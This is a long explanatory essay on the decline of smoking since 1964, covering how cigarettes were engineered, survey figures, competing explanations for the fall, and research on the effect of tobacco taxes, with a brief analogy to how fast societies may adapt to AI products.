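# The decline of smoking since 1964: what brought it down, why it took decades, and what that suggests about adapting to AI

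## The cigarette as an engineered product, and the rise and fall of smoking

Few people smoked cigarettes before the late nineteenth century. In the United States, manufactured cigarettes overtook every other form of tobacco in the early twentieth century. About 42% of American adults smoked by the mid-1960s, compared with about 9% in 2025. Smoking has also fallen in Britain and most other rich countries. Smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease, so its decline has saved millions of lives. But the decline has been slow, and about 25 million American adults still smoke more than sixty years after scientific advisers to the US government concluded, in 1964, that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to taxes, information, laws or changing customs.

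### A smoke mild enough to inhale

In the early 1800s most tobacco users took snuff, chewed the leaf or smoked cigars. Pipe and cigar smokers did not usually inhale the smoke, because it was too harsh. Flue curing, a new way of drying the leaf, changed that. Farmers had cured tobacco over open fires, in the air or in the sun, but in North Carolina in the 1830s they began to hang the leaves on poles and warm them slowly with indirect heat from fireboxes outside. This raises the sugar content of the leaf and makes the smoke much easier to tolerate, according to the historical part of *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health*.

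Sugar has this effect because it makes the smoke less alkaline. Most pipe and cigar smoke is alkaline and uncomfortable to inhale, while cigarette smoke is mildly acidic and easier to inhale. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* links this difference to the cigarette's worldwide dominance. Manufacturers also added sugar. In 1948, some 26 million pounds of refined cane and beet sugar went into American tobacco products, according to a sugar-industry bulletin described in *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*.

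An 1892 editorial, *The Cigarette Evil*, attributed the cigarette's hold on smokers to its low price and to "the pestilent and insinuating practice of inhaling the smoke". It argued that a boy would never smoke enough cigars to seriously harm himself, but that once he got used to cigarettes he would start to inhale and the habit would become fixed. It also mentioned a rumour that makers were slipping opium into cigarettes, since their effect on the brain seemed so unlike that of other tobacco.

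Inhaled smoke carries nicotine into the lungs on very fine particles, and the drug reaches the brain within about 10 seconds, according to *Nicotine and Cardiovascular Health*, a policy brief from the World Heart Federation. Cigarettes produce higher and faster peaks of nicotine than cigars, pipes and most other forms. Each puff delivers 100 to 150 micrograms, and a whole cigarette puts 1 to 2 milligrams into the bloodstream. At ten or more puffs per cigarette, somebody who smokes a pack of twenty a day takes at least 200 small doses, each reaching the brain seconds after the puff.

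Once in the brain, nicotine binds to receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's own chemical messengers, and mimics its action. *Biologically Active Compounds Present in Tobacco Smoke* describes how stimulating these receptors in one brain region, the ventral tegmental area, causes a release of dopamine in another, the nucleus accumbens. Many researchers regard that release as central to every addiction, but nicotine also has many other effects because the receptors come in so many types.

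Manufacturers later learned to adjust how cigarettes delivered nicotine. By the early 1960s Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was using ammonia to "freebase" the nicotine in smoke, converting some of it into a chemical form that the body absorbs more readily. Stevenson and Proctor (2008), in *The SECRET and SOUL of Marlboro*, found that this let the company sell cigarettes with lower measured yields of tar or nicotine that still had the kick smokers wanted.

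### Machines and advertising

The mass market for cigarettes depended on matches and machines as well as a mild smoke. Safety matches, which arrived in the 1850s, made it easy to light up anywhere. In 1881 James Bonsack of Virginia patented a machine that rolled about 200 cigarettes a minute. Modern machines make up to 20,000. In *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* (2012), the historian Robert Proctor credits this speed with much of the fall in manufacturing costs over the past century.

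The great rise in American smoking came only after 1900, two decades after Bonsack's patent and some seventy years after flue curing. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) attributes it to the combination of mass production, a new consumer culture and advertising on an unprecedented national scale. James B. Duke's American Tobacco Company shaped the industry behind this rise. By the 1930s and 1940s, brands were competing on health claims. Old Gold promised "Not a cough in a carload", Camel advertisements claimed that smoking helped digestion, and the makers of Kool gave menthol cigarettes to nose and throat specialists to hand out to patients with colds. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took legal action against each of the major companies over such claims in the 1940s, but its powers were limited and the cases had limited effect.

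The cigarette faced organised opposition from the start, mostly from temperance advocates, religious leaders and health reformers who worried far more about morals and the young than about any specific disease. In the first two decades of the twentieth century, 15 US states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes, but consumption rose anyway.

### How far the cigarette is a supernormal stimulus

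A supernormal stimulus is an artificial cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen built eggs that were larger and more colourful than real ones, and mother birds abandoned their own eggs to sit on them. Male butterflies kept trying to mate with his artificial females, which had bigger and brighter wings. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* recounts how the psychologist Deirdre Barrett later extended the idea to things people make for themselves, such as sweets, junk food, pornography and video games.

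The cigarette fits this idea only in part. Sugar fits it better. Human taste receptors evolved in places where sugar was scarce, and *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* hypothesizes that a highly sweetened diet stimulates them more strongly than anything in those places could, enough to override self-control. Such a diet exaggerates a natural cue, sweetness. Nicotine has no such cue to exaggerate, since it bypasses the senses and acts directly on receptors in the brain. Neuroscientists often use the metaphor that natural rewards "activate" the brain's reward system while drugs "hijack" it. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* collects many examples of that wording and proposes a rival theory.

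Nicotine is a nerve poison that evolved in the tobacco plant to stop animals from eating its leaves. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* points out that this is hard to reconcile with any theory that the drug is simply rewarding, because the evolved response to a poison should be to avoid it. The harshness of older tobacco smoke limited how much of it people took in, but flue curing and sugar weakened that limit by making the smoke less harsh.

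Advertising is arguably closer to Tinbergen's eggs than the drug is, since a picture of a vigorous, admired smoker exaggerates something that people respond to in each other. As with the sweet, the cigarette's makers could tune it to get a stronger response, and the pleasure gave the buyer no warning of a harm that was decades away.

### The curve, and what each survey counts

Two measures describe the rise and fall of smoking: prevalence, the share of a population that currently smokes, and consumption, the number of cigarettes smoked or sold per person. Consumption can fall even if prevalence does not, when the same smokers cut down.

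American cigarette consumption per adult climbed from 1900, dipped in the Great Depression, rose steeply during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 a year, or 12 a day, counting adults who never smoked. The first large studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared in 1950. *The Changing Cigarette* (Hoffmann and Hoffmann, 2001) reports that they pointed to a dose response, meaning that the more cigarettes a person smoked, the higher the risk. Consumption per adult slipped in 1953 and 1954, when such findings first got wide publicity, then rose again until 1963. It wavered for a decade after the 1964 report, then fell every year from 1973, reaching about 1,200 in 2012, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's figures. Total cigarette sales peaked later, at around 630 billion in 1982 by Proctor's account, because the adult population was growing.

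By the early 2010s, cigarette consumption per adult had fallen by nearly three-quarters from its peak, while the share of adults who smoked had only about halved, to roughly 20%. People who still smoked were therefore smoking less, on average, than smokers had at the peak.

US smoking rates come from the National Health Interview Survey, a household survey that counts adults as current smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes and now smoke every day or some days. It excludes military personnel and people living in institutions. *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026) gives a rate of 42.4% for 1965. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults, 2023–2024* (Agaku, 2026) reports 10.8% for 2023 and 9.9% for 2024, the first single-digit figure. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026)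 gives 9.1% for 2025, with a range of 8.6% to 9.7%. That estimate came out before final editing and weighting, so it may change slightly. Fewer than half of the adults the survey approached in 2024 took part, which is another reason not to rely on the decimals.

Smoking prevalence in the United Kingdom fell from 20.2% in 2011 to 10.6% in 2024 and 9.8% in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*, released in October 2026. These figures come from the Annual Population Survey, whose interviewers ask people aged 18 and over whether they have ever smoked cigarettes regularly and, if so, whether they smoke at all nowadays. The survey can miss people who smoke at parties but have never thought of that as regular smoking. A second official survey, which covers Great Britain from age 16, includes occasional smokers but still gave a lower figure for 2025,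 8.7%. Differences of a percentage point between surveys or countries therefore mean very little.

The global figures are broader than cigarette smoking, because the WHO (2025) estimates how many people aged 15 and over use any kind of tobacco, including cigars and chewing tobacco. It uses these estimates partly to judge how well countries are carrying out its tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which took effect in February 2005 (Finegan and Finegan, 2011, *From Discarded Leaf to Global Scourge*). By this count, the world had 1.38 billion tobacco users in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2024, when they made up about one in five adults.

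The prevalence of tobacco use worldwide has fallen by 27% since 2010, but the number of users has fallen by only about 9%, or 120 million, because the population grew. *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a summary by the Pan American Health Organization, mistakenly describes the drop in users as 27%. In Africa, where prevalence is lowest at 9.5%, population growth means the number of users is still rising. The largest change has been among men in the WHO's South-East Asia region, 70% of whom used tobacco in 2000 and 37% in 2024. Men make up more than four in five of the world's users.

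The definition affects the figures within a single country too. In the 2024 US survey, 9.9% of adults smoked cigarettes, but 18.8% used at least one product from a list that also included cigars, smokeless tobacco and e-cigarettes.

### Who still smokes

In 1964 smoking was common across class, sex and race. About 53% of American men and about a third of women smoked. US physicians had smoked too, 60% of them in 1949, but by 2006–2007 only around 2% did. Smoking is now far more common among people with less schooling, less money or manual jobs than among others. The table compares Agaku's American figures for 2024 with British ones for the same year from the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025).

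| Comparison | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Education, US | High-school equivalency certificate (GED): 28.7% | Graduate school: 2.9% |
| Education, UK | No qualifications: 25.5% | Degree or equivalent: 5.1% |
| Family income, US | Below twice the poverty line: 15.8% | Four times the poverty line or more: 5.6% |
| Occupation, US | Construction and manufacturing: 14.2% | Education: 3.7% |
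| Occupation, UK (ages 18–64) | Routine and manual: 18.8% | Managerial and professional: 6.5% |
| Place, US | Rural: 15.4% | Urban: 9.0% |
| Place, UK (average, 2020–2024) | Fenland: 19.8% | Woking: 4.2% |

Fenland, a farming district in eastern England, has roughly the smoking rate that the whole country had in 2011. *Annual adult smoking habits*, a statement from the Local Government Association, which represents English councils, described the same spread when the 2025 figures came out, with close to one adult in five smoking in some areas and fewer than one in 20 in others.

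Years of schooling cannot be the whole explanation, at least in the United States. Among Americans who left school without any certificate, 15.5% smoke, a little over half the rate among those who took the GED, an exam for people who did not finish high school.

Young adults are now less likely to smoke than middle-aged adults, the reverse of what older readers may remember. In the US, 3.4% of people aged 18 to 24 smoked cigarettes in 2024, though far more of them vaped, compared with 13.3% of those aged 45 to 64. In the UK, the rate among people aged 18 to 24 fell from 25.7% in 2011 to 7.2% in 2025, the steepest drop of any age group. In England, around a third of people aged 16 to 24 smoked in 2000 and 8.6% did in 2024, according to *Have we kicked the habit?* from the King's Fund, a British health think tank.

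### Dates, 1950 to 2027

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Wynder and Graham in the US, and Doll and Hill in the UK, publish large studies linking smoking to lung cancer | Hoffmann and Hoffmann |
| December 1953 | Heads of the major US cigarette companies meet in New York and plan a joint response to the evidence | Proctor |
| 1962 | Britain's Royal College of Physicians names smoking as a cause of lung cancer | U.S. Surgeon General |
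| 1964 | The Surgeon General's advisory committee concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men | U.S. Surgeon General |
| 1965 | Congress requires a health warning on cigarette packs | U.S. Surgeon General |
| 1967 | US regulators apply the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertising, which leads to free airtime for antismoking messages | U.S. Surgeon General |
| 1971 | Cigarette advertising leaves US television and radio | U.S. Surgeon General |
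| 1982 | Total US cigarette consumption peaks at about 630 billion | Proctor |
| February 2005 | The FCTC comes into effect | Finegan and Finegan |
| 2024 | US adult prevalence falls below 10% for the first time | Agaku |
| 2026 | The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act becomes law | The King's Fund |
| January 2027 | UK ban on tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 due to begin | The King's Fund |

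## Three views of why smoking fell and what the fall shows

There are three main views of why smoking fell and what the fall shows. The policy view is that deliberate measures ("levers"), such as taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws, brought smoking down, so a society can defend itself against a product like the cigarette. The custom view is that people learned smoking was dangerous, stopped thinking of it as normal and later found other ways to get nicotine, while the laws mostly followed. The delay view is more about timing than cause. It holds that a defence which took most of a century came far too late, and that newer products may not leave that much time. These views overlap, and some people hold more than one.

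### The policy view

Most public-health bodies hold the policy view. The U.S. Surgeon General describes the decline of smoking as "consequent to tobacco control" and as one of public health's greatest successes. Since the 1970s, Kenneth Warner, a former dean of public health at the University of Michigan, has been estimating the effect of the campaign against smoking. The Dartmouth's *Warner applauds U.S. tobacco control efforts* (2011) quotes him calling the progress "probably the greatest public health success story of the past half century". In a statement published by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus says that millions of people worldwide are quitting tobacco or never starting because of what governments have done.

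For almost a decade after the 1964 report, the campaign consisted mostly of informing and persuading people, and cigarette consumption per adult fell only modestly. The public health community considered this a "dismal failure", according to BMSG's *Tobacco*, a Berkeley Media Studies Group paper on what obesity policy can learn from tobacco. But consumption had been rising for most of the century until then, so even holding it level may have been an achievement.

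To measure that achievement, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the campaign. *The effects of the anti-smoking campaign on cigarette consumption* (Warner, 1977) projected the pre-campaign pattern of demand forward and compared it with what Americans actually smoked. Major events such as the 1964 report cut annual consumption per adult by 4 to 5%, but the effect soon wore off. Years of publicity, supported by other policies, did much more. Without them, consumption per adult in 1975 would have been 20 to 30% higher.

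The gap kept widening, and Warner (1989), in *Effects of the antismoking campaign*, put it at 79 to 89% for 1987. He also estimated that 91 million Americans would have been smokers in 1985 without the campaign, while about 56 million actually were. By BMSG's account, consumption would eventually have levelled out at around 6,000 cigarettes a year per adult if the old pattern had continued, roughly 40% above its actual peak. Warner, Sexton and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of tobacco control on adult per capita cigarette consumption*, later extended this kind of projection to 2011, modelling how smoking had spread through the population since 1900 and allowing for wars and specific control measures.

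Other researchers have done the same exercise with deaths. Medical Xpress' *50 years of tobacco control significantly extended lives of 8 million Americans* (2014) describes a study, led by Theodore Holford of Yale, that compared actual deaths with a model of what would probably have happened without tobacco control. It found that eight million people gained nearly 20 years of life each. David Levy of Georgetown University, the senior author, attributes the halving of American smoking to the 1964 report and the tobacco control that followed. He says higher cigarette taxes did the most to make people quit, and smoke-free laws were also very effective.

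If this is right, much of the remaining smoking persists because existing tools aren't being used. The CDC, the US government's disease-control agency, says tobacco control has averted nearly 8 million deaths since 1964 but is still underused. The lesson for other harmful products is fairly hopeful, since a government that wants to reduce their use can learn which measures work and apply them.

### The custom view

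The best argument for the custom view is that groups under much the same laws and taxes have smoked at very different rates. American doctors gave up smoking far ahead of the rest of the country, and people with degrees now smoke far less than people without them. The first lung cancer scare, in 1953 and 1954, reduced consumption a decade before the federal government did much about smoking. The early state bans, passed before most people saw much wrong with cigarettes, did not stop consumption from rising.

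Some health economists also doubt that anti-smoking measures did as much as public-health researchers believe. In a short review of work since the tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with the American states, Kenkel, Lovenheim and Nesson call the research "mixed" on whether smoking fell because of policies or as part of broader trends. Their main example is cigarette taxes. Older studies often compared states at a single point in time and found that people smoked less where taxes were higher. But a state where people dislike smoking may be more willing to tax it, and its residents would smoke less even without the tax. Newer studies follow the same states as their taxes change, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between them. They generally find that smokers respond less to price than the older studies suggested. *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim,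 2022) is a later review of the wider field.

A smaller tax effect leaves more of the decline unexplained, but it doesn't show that custom explains the rest. Kenkel and colleagues say only that economists still disagree about whether taxes reduce smoking and by how much. They leave out the research on smoke-free laws for lack of space.

The claim that customs changed before laws did is easier to find in memoir than in economics. In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, Graham (2010), a programmer and investor who writes essays on technology, remembers that his parents kept ashtrays for guests although neither of them smoked. He says that in about twenty years smoking went from something film stars did in publicity shots to something addicts did in small huddles outside office buildings. He accepts that legislation caused a lot of this change, but argues that the legislation "couldn't have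 happened if customs hadn't already changed". This seems plausible for smoke-free laws in particular. When more than 40% of adults smoked and hosts put out ashtrays for them, a politician who proposed banning smoking in bars would have had little support.

Alternatives to the cigarette, the newest part of the custom view, can explain only the latest part of the decline. More than 100 million people now vape, according to the WHO's first global estimate, and most of the adults among them live in high-income countries. But the American smoking rate had already fallen to 18% by 2012, when e-cigarettes were only starting to catch on. The WHO also doesn't regard e-cigarettes as a remedy. Etienne Krug, one of its directors, told PAHO that they were fuelling "a new wave of nicotine addiction".

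The custom view suggests that governments can help with other products by finding and publicising their dangers. It also suggests that laws are less likely to work if they are passed before people are ready to accept them.

### The delay view

By the U.S. Surgeon General's count, smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the fifty years after the 1964 report, over ten times as many as have died in all of the country's wars. The 20 million include nearly 2.5 million non-smokers who died of heart disease or lung cancer caused by secondhand smoke.

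The policy view's own figures support the same point. The study that credits tobacco control with extending eight million lives also estimates that there were 17.6 million smoking-related deaths over those fifty years, somewhat below the Surgeon General's total. By these figures, which exclude everyone who died before 1964, one of the most successful public-health campaigns in history prevented just under a third of the early deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

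Graham uses the history of smoking to make a general argument about technology. He says technological progress means making things do more of what people want. This is often good, as with a more efficient solar cell, but the same process also concentrates things that people want but wish they didn't. It turned opium into heroin, and it replaced checkers and solitaire with World of Warcraft, an online game that some people play for days on end. Graham doesn't think a society could stop the bad kind of progress without also slowing the good kind, and he thinks bans often do more harm than good.

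Graham then argues that technology is accelerating, so it will turn more and more of the things people like into things they like too much. Societies eventually develop what he calls "antibodies". Cigarettes spread like an infectious disease through a population never exposed to it before. Customs changed as people learned of the dangers, but this took "on the order of 100 years". If new addictive products keep arriving faster and customs form no faster than they did for cigarettes, customs will protect people less and less.

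Graham concludes that people will increasingly have to work out for themselves what to avoid, and that those who do will look eccentric, because what most people do will differ more and more from what is good for them. Avoiding new products won't be enough, he says, because familiar ones change too. He got hooked on the internet because it became addictive while he was already using it. He also considers whether societies could mass-produce customs to keep up with these changes. His example is the revival of evangelical Christianity in the US, which he suspects is partly a reaction to drugs, but he worries that such a broad solution would mean rejecting science too.

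Competition between sellers gives another reason for pessimism. A company that makes its product a little harder to resist can take customers from its rivals, who then have to do the same or lose sales. This can continue well past the point where customers come to harm. Buyers can taste how sweet a chocolate bar is but not how healthy it is, so the market rewards sweetness. People can refuse, but self-control evolved among much weaker temptations, and it takes effort even for people who have plenty of it. Regulation has limits too, because regulators have more reason to act on a spectacular failure that makes the news than on a mild harm spread over millions of people.

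There are two fairly good replies to this. The first is that making things more addictive probably gets harder. People found the easy steps, such as refining opium into heroin, long ago, and the remaining steps may take much more work. In science, the number of researchers has grown enormously, but discoveries have not kept pace. The same could be true of addictive products, in which case addiction would not accelerate along with technology. The second reply is that buyers can anticipate the danger. Someone who expects a game to take over their life may never buy it, which gives its maker a reason to make it less addictive. This works only for people who judge their own self-control accurately, and the number of unhappy addicts suggests that many do not.

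*The age of superstimuli*, a blog post about supernormal stimuli, is pessimistic. It describes a day of amplified temptations, from sugary cereal at breakfast to websites whose owners test every small detail to keep visitors longer. It argues that the norms that once limited excess have withered, leaving only self-control and some regulation. It says defence is "lagging far behind offense", and that banning addictive algorithms will be nearly impossible, given how hard it has been to ban addictive substances. Smoking fits part of this argument poorly, because the norm against it grew much stronger during the same decades in which many of those other temptations were multiplying.

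### Four questions that divide the views

**Did the levers cause the fall?** Warner's projections can't answer this because they measure the campaign as a whole, combining the effects of news of the danger, private persuasion and public policy. Someone who holds the custom view could therefore accept all his numbers. The projections also depend on how much further smoking would have risen after 1963 without the campaign. If it was already close to its peak, the campaign achieved less than they suggest.

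Natural experiments, in which a tax or law applies in some places and not others, would be better evidence because researchers can compare the two groups. If smoking was falling at the same rate in both groups beforehand, and then fell faster where the measure applied, the measure was probably responsible. There are no randomised field trials of cigarette taxes, as Kenkel and colleagues point out, and states may raise their taxes because attitudes to smoking are already changing. Researchers can adjust for each state's existing trend, but that can also hide a real effect if it builds up over time. Even if each measure had some effect, the policy view explains most of the decline only if those effects add up to most of it.

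**Did norms lead the law or follow it?** Repeated surveys could show whether people had turned against smoking in places like restaurants before their state banned it there, and whether opinion moved just as quickly in states without a ban. An especially useful test is a national smoke-free law imposed on a town that never asked for one. If people there obey the law and come to support it, the law has changed the norm. If they ignore it until local opinion shifts, Graham is right. Both could be true at different times. A small change in custom could make a modest law possible, and the law could then change custom further.

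**Was the delay unavoidable?** For about half of Graham's hundred years, American smoking was rising and nobody had yet published a large study linking it to lung cancer. Some of the later delay may have been unavoidable too, because lung cancer takes decades to appear and addicted adults find it hard to quit. But the cigarette companies worked together against the evidence, and governments that had it could have acted sooner. Researchers can use company records to find how much time the industry gained, and can compare countries that had the same knowledge but acted at different dates to find how much time governments lost.

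Countries where smoking fell later provide a partial test, since they could start with knowledge that took Americans decades to acquire. Smoking in the United States took about forty years to halve after 1965. In the WHO's South-East Asia region, the share of men who use any kind of tobacco nearly halved in 24 years. The Western Pacific region had the same science, but tobacco use there fell only from 25.8% of adults in 2010 to 22.9% in 2024, and 43.3% of men still use it, according to PAHO. So a faster decline is possible, but knowing about the danger doesn't guarantee one.

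**Does the timescale carry over to AI?** A company can adjust an AI system to its users' reactions far more often than a cigarette maker could redesign a cigarette, which favours the delay view. But some harms from AI may appear much sooner than lung cancer did, and the response could then start sooner. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing how long it takes to measure a harm reliably after a product appears, how long customs and laws then take to change, and whether each further increase in a product's hold on its users is harder to achieve than the last. Graham's estimate comes from one product. Measuring the same delays for online games and social media would show whether societies are responding faster.

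## Taxes and prices

Cigarette taxes are a good test of the policy view, because governments have raised them often, by known amounts, and in some places but not others. American states alone raised theirs more than 100 times between 1998 and 2008, according to Callison and Kaestner's *Do Higher Tobacco Taxes Reduce Adult Smoking?* (2012). Nearly all estimates suggest that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. Economists disagree about how much less, and about whether today's smokers respond as strongly as earlier ones did.

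### How a tax reaches the smoker

A cigarette tax is usually a fixed sum per pack. The manufacturer or distributor pays it and then tries to recover it from the buyer. Economists call the share of the tax that is added to the retail price "pass-through". If a $1 tax raises the price by $1, pass-through is complete. But brand loyalty gives cigarette companies some freedom to set prices, so a tax may raise prices less than a government expects. Companies can also add increases of their own, as they did in the US after the 1998 settlement.

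When cigarette prices rise, some smokers quit, others smoke less, and some people who would have started never do. *Health economists, tobacco control and international development*, a history of this research, reports that about half of the effect of price comes from fewer people smoking and half from the remaining smokers smoking less. Tobacconomics, a research group that studies tobacco taxes, estimates that a 10% price rise reduces the share of adults who smoke by nearly 2%, increases quitting by almost 4% and reduces starting among young people by more than 4%.

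Tobacco companies themselves have told investors that taxes hurt sales. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes an October 2008 filing in which R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, blamed lower sales on tax rises and manufacturers' own price increases, and expected this to continue. Companies have to warn investors about risks, though, and legal sales can fall without a fall in smoking.

### Price elasticity

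Price elasticity is the percentage change in consumption that goes with a one per cent change in price:

price elasticity = percentage change in consumption ÷ percentage change in price

The price elasticity of demand is normally negative, because consumption falls as the price rises. At an elasticity of -0.4, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 4%.

It would be wrong to conclude that doubling the price cuts consumption by 40%. If the elasticity stays constant, each further rise removes a percentage of what is left, so the formula for a large change is:

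new consumption = old consumption × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

At a price elasticity of -0.4, doubling the price reduces consumption by 24%, because 2^-0.4 is about 0.76. If half of the response comes from fewer people smoking, the elasticity of prevalence is about -0.2, and doubling the price reduces prevalence by 13%. In a country where 10% of adults smoke, the rate would fall to 8.7%.

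Some studies measure the response to the tax instead of the price, which gives a much smaller elasticity. Suppose a pack costs $5, including $1 of state tax. A 10% rise in the tax adds 10 cents, or 2% of the price. At a price elasticity of -0.4, consumption falls by 0.8%. The same fall gives a tax elasticity of only -0.08, because it is divided by the 10% rise in the tax instead of the 2% rise in the price.

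### How much adults respond

The usual starting point is Gallet and List's *Cigarette demand* (2003), a meta-analysis that combined 523 estimates of price elasticity from earlier studies. Tobacco in Australia's *Price elasticity of demand for tobacco products* gives the mean as -0.48, from 86 studies published up to 2001. For adults aged 24 and over, the median was only -0.32. Gallet and List also found that the estimates depended partly on the researchers' data, their methods and how they modelled demand, so I wouldn't treat the mean as a fixed fact about smokers.

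Callison and Kaestner studied very large tax increases, where any effect on smoking should be easiest to see. They used national surveys from 1995 to 2007 to compare smoking before and after 22 increases of more than 55 cents a pack in 19 American states. For each increase, they chose comparison states that had similar smoking rates beforehand and did not change their own taxes. Oklahoma, for example, raised its tax from $0.23 to $1.03 in January 2005. Six states had similar smoking rates, but one of them, Kentucky, also raised its tax during the period, so they compared Oklahoma with the other five.

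In these comparisons, a 10% tax rise was associated with a fall of only 0.2% in both the share of adults who smoked every day and the number of cigarettes smoked. In a more conventional analysis of all the states, the corresponding falls were 0.3 to 0.6% in daily smoking and 0.3 to 0.4% in cigarettes. Callison and Kaestner concluded that it would take a tax rise of around 100% to cut adult smoking by as much as 5%.

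Doubling the tax raises the price by much less than 100%, so this result is less damaging to the case for cigarette taxes than it sounds. Tobacconomics has disputed the impression it leaves. If state tax made up a fifth of the price, as in the $5 pack above, the conventional analysis implies a price elasticity of -0.15 to -0.3 for daily smoking, which is about what Tobacconomics itself estimates for adult prevalence. The comparison of matched states implies a price elasticity of about -0.1, which is low but less certain than it looks. When Callison and Kaestner tested their method, they could not rule out a false tax elasticity of about -0.1 for the number of cigarettes, five times the size of the effect they found.

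Their other evidence against a large tax effect is stronger. Smoking fell steadily between 1983 and 1990, when American cigarette taxes barely changed in real terms, and it kept falling with no noticeable change in the trend between 1998 and 2008, when taxes nearly doubled. The decline might have slowed without the higher taxes, but a large effect should probably have been visible in the trend.

One possible explanation is that people who were easily put off by price had already quit, leaving smokers who were more attached to cigarettes. But Callison and Kaestner cite an earlier study of tax rises after 2001 that doesn't fit this explanation. It found elasticities of around -0.3 for whether people aged 45 to 59 smoked at all, a much stronger response than in most earlier estimates for older adults.

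The fullest survey of this research is the 2022 review by DeCicca and colleagues, which covers taxes, smoking bans and rules meant to make tobacco less appealing. *Directions in the Economics of Smoking* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2017) had already described the research on smoking policies as mixed. Taxes may still reduce smoking, but the mixed findings are a reason to be careful about crediting them with a decline that was already under way.

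### Whether teenagers still respond

Teenagers have less money than adults and are less likely to be heavily addicted, so economists expected them to respond more to price, and most early studies found that they did. Carpenter and Cook (2008) used school surveys from 1991 to 2005 to track how teenage smoking changed within each state as its cigarette tax changed. They found that higher taxes reduced teenage smoking, but by less than older studies had suggested, according to *Can Cigarette Taxes Still Reduce Teen Smoking*.

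Hansen, Sabia and Rees (2015) added four rounds of the same surveys, from 2007 to 2013. Over the whole period, higher taxes were still associated with less teenage smoking. In the four new rounds alone, they found little evidence that taxes had any effect.

Hansen, Rees and Sabia note in *Have Cigarette Taxes Lost their Bite?* (2017) that the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 11% in 2015. Teenage smoking kept falling while the measured effect of taxes disappeared, which supports the custom view, at least for this group and these years. However, four rounds of surveys contain far fewer tax changes than the full series, and an effect is harder to detect when fewer teenagers smoke, so the surveys may have missed a small effect of taxes.

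### Rich and poor countries

In 1999 a World Bank review concluded that a 10% price rise would cut tobacco consumption by about 4% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones. The reasoning is that a pack of cigarettes takes a larger share of a poor person's income. But later estimates have narrowed the gap. Aungkulanon, Pitayarangsarit and colleagues (2019), in *Smoking prevalence and attributable deaths in Thailand*, report that most studies in low- and middle-income countries find a fall of 4 to 6%.

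Felsinger and Groman (2022), in *Price Policy and Taxation as Effective Strategies for Tobacco Control*, estimated an elasticity of -0.66 for Austria between 1997 and 2015, but the result was not statistically significant. After they excluded two unusual years and removed a variable from the model, the estimate was -0.69 and significant. Because they started with only 19 yearly observations, this is weak evidence that Austrians respond more to prices than other Europeans or Americans. Felsinger and Groman also think Austrian smokers have become more responsive over time, the opposite of what Callison and Kaestner expected in the United States.

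Most governments could still raise tobacco taxes a good deal. Felsinger and Groman say that only 13% of the world's people live in countries with appropriate tobacco taxes. Hefler (2024), in *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts*, describes a study by Ngo and colleagues that scored countries' tax policies between 2014 and 2020. Countries' modest improvements reduced cigarette consumption by about 3%. Ngo and colleagues estimated that the best possible policies would have reduced it by 21% worldwide and by 28% in low- and middle-income countries. The 21% and 28% figures are projections based on the assumption that smokers would respond to very large changes much as they did to small ones.

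### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how governments choose taxes. Even studies that follow the same states over time can overstate a tax's effect if residents were already turning against smoking when their state raised it. Tax increases that states adopt mainly to close a budget gap are more informative because they depend less on public opinion about smoking.

Smokers can also avoid the tax by driving to a cheaper state or buying smuggled cigarettes. Local sales then fall by more than smoking does, so sales figures exaggerate the response to price. Canada had this problem in the early 1990s, when large tax increases led to widespread smuggling. To correct for it, Gruber, Sen and Stabile (2003), in *Estimating Price Elasticities When There is Smuggling*, left out the provinces and years with the most smuggling, and separately used surveys of household spending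 on smoking. Both methods gave an elasticity a little stronger than -0.45, so most of the response to price was a real fall in smoking.

Surveys that ask people how much they smoke avoid this error because they include smuggled cigarettes. But they measure the effect of a state's tax, which can differ from the effect of a higher price. If a state's smokers can easily buy across the border, a survey will correctly show that the tax did little, even if they would have cut down had every pack become more expensive.

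Counting cigarettes can also miss a change in how people smoke them. Jérôme Adda and Francesca Cornaglia (2006) studied American smokers' levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They found that when taxes rose, smokers drew more nicotine from each cigarette, so their intake fell by less than their cigarette count. Other economists later questioned whether this result was robust. If it is right, a tax that persuades someone to smoke 15 cigarettes a day instead of 20 improves their health less than it would if they smoked each cigarette as before. People who quit would still get the full benefit.

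### How high a tax can go

Australia has raised cigarette taxes further than almost any other country, with repeated increases since 2010. By 2025 a legal pack of 20 cost around A$40, while illicit packs often sold for less than half as much. Tobacco tax revenue peaked at about A$16 billion in 2019–20 and had fallen by more than half by 2024–25, even though the tax on each cigarette had gone up.

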